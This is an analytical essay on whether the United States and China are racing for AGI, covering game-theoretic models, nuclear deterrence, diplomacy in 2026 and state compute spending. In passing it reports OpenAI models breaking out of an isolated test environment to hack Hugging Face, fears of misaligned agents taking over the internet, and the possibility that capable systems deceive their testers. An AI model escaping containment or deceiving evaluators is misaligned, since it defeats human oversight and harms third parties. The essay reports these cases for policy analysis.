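- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- A Chinese state newspaper put it at about 3 percent in October, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

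Bloomberg's record low was more than twice the figure Stanford published two months earlier, so these measures aren't interchangeable. A difference in test scores also doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up. A lead measured in months is more useful for judging a race, though no public ranking covers laboratories' unreleased models.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). But an American lead over one Chinese company wouldn't be enough. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading companies at the American frontier and a changing group of dozens in China.

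China has therefore kept up well without leading. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House collection that its leaders might be content to remain a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing what they could, and trying to put the technology to better use. That strategy works only while being months behind does China no harm. A lead of four to nine months is about what Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive if AI starts improving very quickly.

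### From better AI to power

An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but a state would still have to build the factories, make the drones and train an army to use them. The political scientist James Fearon stresses these delays in his chapter of the Perry World House collection. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge, and greater intelligence doesn't remove their disagreements. AI's small effect on GDP so far is consistent with this, though AGI could do much more of the work itself.

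Physical limits could also give a follower time. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in Forethought's illustration of a sudden break in trade, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level for a while. If software progress levels off, a follower could soon have equally good AI while the leader is still building factories and power stations. China might even be ahead at that stage. Situational Awareness itself emphasizes how fast China adds generating capacity.

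Even a large advantage may not let a country impose its will. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. But these wars are better evidence about occupying a country than about disarming one. American forces overthrew Iraq's government in about three weeks, and a state with AGI might only need to destroy its rival's data centres.

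Fearon expects AGI to bring military benefits. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour the defender if both sides had it, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon thinks Aschenbrenner is probably wrong to expect superintelligence to make a lagging state's nuclear weapons useless. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't make North Korea give up its weapons programme. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

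To escape this, the winner of an AGI race would need a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and thousands of things would have to go right. Suppose the strike had 1,000 independent steps, all of which had to succeed. If each step were 99.9 percent reliable, the strike would have a 37 percent chance of working. If each were 99.99 percent reliable, the chance would be 90 percent. Because nobody could rehearse the operation realistically, the attacker couldn't be sure which figure was right.

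A perfect defence would be harder still. The weaker state could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the other country, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or by hiding weapons on the seabed. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. States could protect their nuclear command systems from hacking by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks. A successful attack would probably disable the systems only temporarily.

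Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he argues that if AGI could do anything imaginable, racing for it would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with it.

Fearon's argument is convincing if the rival has time to prepare. Submarines and mobile launchers exist now, but better-protected command systems and weapons hidden abroad might take years to put in place. If the leader gained decades of technology in a few months, the laggard would need to have started preparing beforehand. He accepts that this arms race would be costly and dangerous in itself.

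Deterrence also protects a state from conquest much better than from decline. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence. It counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons might keep the Party in power without helping China remain a great power. Chinese leaders would not be satisfied with a position like North Korea's, even if it kept them safe from invasion.

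### What a winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do if it got AGI a year before China. America's success would prove AGI possible and frighten China into its own crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek international approval for air strikes, or share the technology to placate China. It could also do nothing and have a year of very fast growth before China's AGIs arrived. Gwern complains that supporters of racing rarely choose one of these options, and suspects that governments would prefer whatever was easiest at the time.

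The atomic bomb is an uncomfortable precedent. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. An attack might have preserved the American monopoly, but Gwern argues that the United States was never going to launch one.

Some supporters of racing do have a plan for using a lead. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once American victory was clear. Mateusz quotes Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Both plans depend on a lasting lead. If China expected to catch up in seven months, it could refuse the offer and wait.

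On Forethought's route, the leader would not need to attack its rivals, since it could keep its technology from them and outgrow them. It could also claim unowned resources, especially in space, where far more solar energy is available because less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. But it would have to keep its technology secret for years, and a rival that saw what was happening might try to stop it.

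If neither country would use its lead to stop the other, coming second would be much less harmful than racing governments fear. But each government may trust itself with a lead and expect its rival to abuse one. It might then race to avoid losing, even if it saw little else to gain from winning.

### From near-total dominance to a modest lead

At one end of the range, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between the sole owner of superintelligence and the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Forethought thinks dominance is possible, but only for a country, or more likely an alliance, that works hard to prevent copying. Fearon expects the winner to gain useful military advantages but little power to coerce a nuclear state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if the winner can't dominate the other states, losing is much less frightening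 because the losers may eventually catch up.

Abraham and colleagues' model shows how much this disagreement matters. Take the earlier example, in which being first is worth 100 and the expected harm from racing is 10, and change only the value of second place. The temptation to race is then a fifth of the first-mover advantage. The values of second place below are only illustrations:

| What coming second means | Value of second place | Temptation to race | Net gain from breaking a mutual pause |
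|---|---|---|---|
| Subjugation | −100 | 40 | 30 |
| Lasting weakness | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Catching up after some costly years | 60 | 8 | −2 |
| Catching up within months | 90 | 2 | −8 |

Raising the value of second place from 20 to 60 cuts the temptation to race from 16 to 8. That is less than the expected harm of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. The change happens at a value of 50. At 60, each country still needs to be more than 80 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does the same, but at 90 it needs to be only 20 percent confident.

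A mutual pause holds only if both governments believe that second place is tolerable. If Washington values second place at 60 and Beijing values it at 20, Beijing gains by breaking the pause. Washington, expecting this, does better by racing too, even though it would have kept the pause if it had trusted Beijing to do the same.

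## Whether the United States and China are racing

Many people in Washington are sure that China is racing for AGI. American restraint alone would probably achieve little if they are right, but if China isn't racing, the United States could start a race by trying to win one. The models can't show whether the two countries are racing, because their predictions depend on each government's payoffs, and outsiders can only guess how Chinese or American leaders value the outcomes.

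### What would count as a race

Most governments want a strong AI industry, and AI companies compete whether or not governments want them to. A state is racing for AGI only if it is trying to get AGI before a rival and is giving something up to get it sooner. Four signs help to distinguish this from ordinary support for AI:

| Sign | State racing for AGI | State promoting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Reaching AGI before a rival | Growth, exports and better public services |
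| Secrecy | Stops companies from publishing or selling their best work | Lets companies publish and sell it |
| Central direction | Tells laboratories what to build, or merges them | Helps companies but lets them choose |
| Risks accepted for speed | Skips safety work it would otherwise want | Has no special reason to hurry |

Speeches are weak evidence of whether the two countries are racing, because a president can promise victory without committing to anything, and a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it. The risks a state accepts are better evidence, because a state that only wants a bigger economy has less reason to accept them.

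Companies can race without their governments. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If Coxon is right, two American companies are racing, quite possibly against each other more than against China. The American government hasn't stopped them, but that doesn't show that it is racing too.

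### The argument that the Chinese race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also don't think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They suspect that some Americans believe the story and others exaggerate it deliberately. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than officials do and may profit from their alarm.

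The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that American policymakers and think tanks treat the contest as zero-sum and believe that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win.

Anthropic is one American company that promotes this view. Clark (2025), one of its co-founders, told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably be authoritarian, and that America had to prevail. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead. The company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. However, Chhabra's claim is about what China could do, and a country that is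 able to catch up may not be trying to reach AGI first.

There is also a serious case that the two countries are racing. China's leaders may not need to mention AGI, because they already want to overtake the United States in technology generally. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) describes a Chinese grand strategy to "catch up and surpass" America and to be able to defeat its forces. Some Chinese writers also describe a contest. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that all the major countries see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of the future and are competing fiercely for it. A country that is behind also has good reason to hide its ambitions and call for cooperation, since either might persuade the country ahead to slow down.

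This shows that China is competing hard and could race if it chose to, but not that the Chinese state has made AGI its goal or is accepting extra danger to get there first. The argument about hidden ambitions treats both Chinese threats and Chinese reassurances as signs of a race, so nothing China said could count against the argument.

### What China says and does

China's national AI plan of 2017 set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 was mostly about adoption, with a target of more than 90 percent for AI devices and agents by 2030. A government could pursue all of these goals without believing that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

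The best evidence that the Chinese state is not racing is that Chinese companies release so many of their models openly. Zhou points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 are all open-weight models, so even American competitors can use them. A government that expected the next few models to decide the balance of power would probably stop this. But openness also suits a country that is slightly behind, because it attracts users and the country has no lead to lose. An order from Beijing for its best laboratories to stop publishing would be a much stronger sign of a race than any speech.

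Chinese laboratory leaders talk about the kind of progress that worries American safety researchers. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in 2025. The distinction matters because Aschenbrenner's argument for racing depends on superintelligence. A company that expects AI to become about as capable as its engineers will see a large market, but not necessarily a chance for China to dominate the world.

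Some Chinese scholars doubt even AI's economic value. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that heavy spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

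The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later, in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so it was probably not an editor's oversight. But some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term is also slightly ambiguous, and some read it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

Qing wants governments to draw red lines for safety while leaving industry room to experiment, but he doesn't ask anyone to slow down. He blames export controls by countries he doesn't name for destroying trust between the great powers, and says this loss of trust has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. His remedy, which is very modest for a threat to human survival, is to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

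An earlier commentary on the same website helps explain the gap. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) took this as evidence that the danger was real, but blamed America's market-led approach for giving safety too little weight. He also insisted that the answer was not to stop developing AI.

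At least some official Chinese publications describe loss of control as a serious risk, which gives some hope of mutual restraint. But they also present it as largely an American failing. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its rival is more careless has an extra reason to deploy first, which he called the saviour premium. Greater Chinese concern about AI could therefore make China more cautious or more eager to overtake the United States.

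### What the United States says and does

American officials say much more plainly that they are racing. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan described a race for global dominance, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews. The order is weak evidence of a race for superintelligence because the term had not yet been defined.

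The US government's actions are less consistent than its language. The Department of War gave some evidence of a race when it told commanders to worry more about slowness than "imperfect alignment", though it was referring to existing AI. Zhou also reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. That would give Washington a stake in the companies, but not control of their research.

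On the other hand, the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou sees this as a sign of deep contradictions in Washington over who controls AI. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would presumably try harder to get along with one of its best laboratories. Washington has also let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that it hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture.

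In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei said that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back. He liked export controls because they could preserve an American lead without adding to the haste. A state that relies on them wants to win but isn't necessarily hurrying, so it could be racing if judged by its stated aims but not if judged by the risks it accepts. This distinction may not seem very important in Beijing. In October, *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, by the analyst Mei Yang (2026), described the United States as turning AI into a national project of strategic competition.

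On this evidence, the United States has declared the aim of a racing state and behaves like one in some ways. China aims to compete in technology, but there is little public evidence that its government is racing for AGI in particular. Neither country has a publicly visible project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

### The autumn of 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September. The central document was an essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents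 might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He did not propose halting training, and he said that pacing progress could preserve "the United States' lead in AI".

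China was unlikely to welcome that last point. Along with proposing a joint slowdown, Amodei asked Washington to keep China behind by refusing to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

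Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. Before the visit, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined that Xi would probably answer a request for a slowdown by saying that if Americans were worried that their AI was out of control, they should do something about it. But on 26 September the two governments agreed on a formal AI dialogue, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that they would also set up a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term for AI, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's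 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

Eight days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI might be a step towards central direction, but a task force falls far short of a national laboratory.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese government's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no mention of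 the military agreement in any written statement after the talks.

The two accounts don't contradict each other, but the American one describes agreements and the Chinese one mostly describes a principle. The principle wasn't new, since Zhong had used almost the same words about human control in July and Qing had used them again three days before the meeting. Biden and Xi had been more specific in 2024, when both governments recorded an agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new guardrails are weak evidence of restraint until somebody writes them down.

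On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

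### Which game the two countries seem to be in

Amodei's position is almost exactly like that of a player in a coordination game. He would rather have both countries pause than have the United States race alone, but he expects China to race, so he won't pause first.

Abraham and colleagues' example shows why he might want a pause but oppose one by the United States alone. In that example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16/*c*, where *c* is the expected harm from racing. If "very low" means 5 percent, holding back makes sense only if *c* exceeds 320, which is four times the first-mover advantage. If racing carried a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to be about 27 times as bad as coming second instead of first. A person might accept that figure if they feared extinction, but not if they feared a very expensive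 disaster.

Trump speaks as if he is in a different game. If the danger is a hoax, *c* is zero, and racing is the better choice whatever China does. His talk of guardrails in November suggests he may have become more worried, but on the day he met Xi he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The most important disagreement about the game may therefore be within the United States, between Trump, who doubts the danger, and company leaders, who say they fear it.

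None of this conduct confirms that a winner-take-all prize makes states race. AI already earns money and has military uses, so both governments would promote it even if they thought AGI was impossible. If American officials believed that nothing else would matter should China pull ahead, they would probably do much more than they have. They would at least keep the best chips in the country and settle their dispute with Anthropic. Either they don't quite believe it or they can't organise themselves to act, and both explanations count against models in which a state calculates the value of the prize and races accordingly.

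Tan's model fits even less well, because it starts when each state expects the other to deploy an AGI. A government that expected this would be unlikely to settle for a dialogue and an incident channel. Expectations could change quickly if one country's systems began improving themselves without much human help, and the present calm isn't good evidence of what would happen then.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

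In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. He found that many people who made this argument began by saying they weren't experts on China, even though the conclusion depends entirely on China's intentions.

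Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. In the coordination game from the beginning, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing is worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. Suppose China is willing to hold back, but American officials think there is only an even chance that it will. They expect holding back to be worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from racing, so the United States races. China sees this and races too, because 3 is better than 0, and each state gets 3 instead of 4. American officials then see China racing and conclude that they were right all along, although China raced only in response.

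China might race because it fears that the Americans have misjudged it, even if they haven't. If Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance that the United States will race out of suspicion, holding back has an expected value of 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, and racing is worth 3. China would then race first, although it wanted restraint and the Americans may have wanted it too.

Assuming that China is racing is prudent only if a race wouldn't itself be the worst outcome. With these payoffs the assumption is safer, since racing against a peaceful rival lowers a state's payoff by 1 and trusting a racing rival lowers it by 3. But with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, in which racing is far more dangerous, the first mistake lowers it by 8 and the second by 1.

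In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's best choice is the same whatever it believes its rival will do. People who insist that China is racing are therefore implicitly treating the contest as a coordination game, in which being wrong about this would matter a great deal.

The Manhattan Project began with a similar mistake about Germany, which never joined the race. But the Soviet Union learned about the American project from its spies and built its own bomb.

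Something similar may be happening with AI, though more slowly. American companies call for a lead over China, and American officials restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to contain China, so they dismiss a proposed slowdown as part of that plan. To Americans, the rejection then seems to confirm that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China isn't racing now, it may come to feel that it has to.

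## What state-funded compute adds to the race

Budgets are further evidence of what governments want, because money spent on one aim can't be spent on another. Much of the public money for AI goes into compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Governments can also keep compute from a rival, which is much harder to do with ideas.

### Why compute is easy to buy and to deny

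A government can order more chips this year, but not more experienced AI researchers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make a similar point about developers, who can respond more easily to cheaper machines than to a change in researchers' wages. Compute also makes up more than half of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's analysis *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies*, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

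Denial works because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this concentration as one of the main reasons governments can use compute to control AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wants to use both methods, to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

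In the entry condition, a subsidy lowers the cost of racing and denial lowers the rival's odds of winning. But a subsidy lowers the cost only for the company that receives it. The state that pays it saves nothing unless private investors also contribute or the compute has other uses. In the earlier example with 5 percent feasibility odds, racing had an expected gain of $375 billion, so a state that spent $500 billion on data centres would expect to lose $125 billion. The spending would be worthwhile if the state recovered more than that through rent, research or resale, which is easier to imagine for a data centre than for a bomb factory.

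Once a state has bought the chips, their price no longer counts against racing. A state that built data centres for its hospitals could therefore join a race later, even if its odds of winning were too low to have justified building them for the race.

Denying a rival compute can make racing less attractive to the state that does it. Suppose that, because export controls hold the rival back, racing would add only 10 percentage points to the state's chance of winning, instead of 25. If AGI is feasible, the expected gain is then 0.10 × $50 trillion, or $5 trillion, which equals the expected loss from 5 points of added catastrophe risk. The state would gain nothing by racing even if racing were free. The rival would also have more reason to smuggle chips or learn to make its own.

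### The "Manhattan Project" for AGI and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, which it defined as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and to give the project priority for supplies, but it named no budget. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover" but that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch.

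Two years later, the United States has no public programme of this kind. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The technology chapters of the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from chips to finished models.

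President Trump's Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy, began in November 2025. His executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. By July 2026 the federal government had committed more than $5 billion, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The work includes finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, detecting biological threats and designing weapons faster.

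The money is spread thinly, across 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the larger awards, announced in October, total $159 million, an average of about $13 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). That is too little to train a leading model. Some of the money may not be new, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

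The government is also receiving compute from the companies it might have subsidised. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

The US government has spent far more on making chips than on Genesis. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for domestic chip factories, largely because the United States depended on Taiwan for the most advanced chips.

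### What China and Europe spend

China's largest relevant programme is also for chips. It is the third round of the national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A separate national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Since 2022 the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan has linked eight computing hubs, sending work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and power. Some local governments give AI companies vouchers for renting compute, and some have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, which tend to need more power for the same work.

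In July 2026 the European Union opened bidding for seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It offered €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion had been committed. In November European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still expected about €30 billion in total, and said Europe's wider plans for technological independence would need at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

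Private commitments are much larger. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). A week later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Programme | Amount | Main purpose |
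|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion in federal money | Faster science, including weapons design |
| CHIPS Act factory subsidies | $39 billion | Making chips in the United States |
| China's third chip fund | About $47 billion | Making chips in China |
| China's national AI fund | About $8 billion | Investment in AI companies |
| EU gigafactories | About $33 billion, two-thirds of it private | European access to compute |
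| Anthropic's commitments | $900.9 billion, running to 2045 | Training and selling AI models |

The last row isn't directly comparable to the other budgets because it covers almost two decades, and $213.8 billion of the original total was conditional or open to termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is a fairer comparison. At that rate, all the federal money for Genesis would cover less than one month of Anthropic's bills, and the whole European plan would cover less than six.

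### Bets on AGI or insurance

If AGI has a 50 percent chance of being feasible and first place is worth $50 trillion more than second, then each percentage point a state adds to its chance of winning, given that AGI is feasible, is worth $250 billion before counting any danger. Governments that believed this would probably spend more than $5 billion or $30 billion. Those that don't may value the prize much less, or doubt that spending more would improve their chances.

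A third explanation for the small public budget in the United States is that private investors are already paying. A government that wants to win the race to AGI can provide permits, electricity and export controls and let companies pay for the compute, so low public spending is weak evidence that it isn't racing.

Europe has no company spending at Anthropic's rate, so its public plans are more informative. In arguing for the gigafactories, European officials cite the worry that foreign governments could use Europe's dependence on their technology as a weapon, and a Commission report noted that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American. They don't argue that the gigafactories are worth building for a small chance of reaching AGI first, though that case would be easy to make. With the same numbers, $33 billion would be worth spending if it raised Europe's odds of winning by 0.13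 of a percentage point without adding danger. The seven separate sites, open to many users, also suit a plan to supply European companies better than an attempt to build AGI first.

The gigafactories are incomplete insurance because, as Stan notes, the chips will still be American. They would protect Europe if an American cloud company cut off its service, but not if Washington stopped chip exports.

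China's spending also looks mostly like industrial policy, even as its critics describe it. A November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that China is using "state policy and capital" to spread its open-weight models and make other countries dependent on them. That would be a serious commercial and security challenge, but China could do it without reaching AGI first. The chip funds are more ambiguous, because a country would need its own chips to win a race for AGI against the United States but would also want them if it only feared losing access to Nvidia's.

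### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Developers can use cheap compute for safety research as well as for more capable systems, so a subsidy doesn't always make AI more dangerous. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. The developer with better performance is more likely to win, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms everybody.

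**Performance = B × (compute for performance)^β**

**Odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ**

*A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. θ, the most important quantity, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance that the developer causes no disaster.

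If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles performance. Four times the compute for safety would also double the odds of safety if performance stayed the same. But the doubled performance divides those odds by 2^θ. Starting from a 90 percent chance of safety, the results of using four times as much compute for both purposes are:

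| θ | Odds of safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

In the first row, cheap compute helps because safety research more than keeps up. In the last row, cheap compute makes matters worse, and a tax on it would be better than a subsidy.

Nobody knows which row describes AGI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. That is some evidence for a low θ, but the models were chatbots that nobody expected to escape control. If more capable systems get better at deceiving their testers, θ could be much higher.

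### Subsidising one developer

Governments usually subsidise only their own countries' companies. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can use its cheap compute for safety. A large lead has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, because the developer uses it to compete harder.

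Choosing the better developer to subsidise doesn't reliably prevent harm. Jensen and colleagues test subsidies that halve one developer's price for compute. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the other, but subsidising neither can be better still. Subsidising a developer who takes safety more seriously is clearly beneficial only if its competitor is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their attitudes to safety differ only slightly, the subsidy may do harm.

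The result about very large subsidies assumes that developers want performance only to win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it weakens if a developer also values advanced AI for its own sake, as states do when AI brings them money and weapons. A state far ahead of its rivals might then still hurry. Developers also can't enter or leave the race in the model, and the researchers checked their claims by computer over many cases instead of proving them.

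On these results, a state should subsidise overwhelmingly or not at all, and current public programmes are far too small to be overwhelming. Five billion dollars would barely change a contest in which one company owes $70.7 billion in a year.

### Export controls and chip sales

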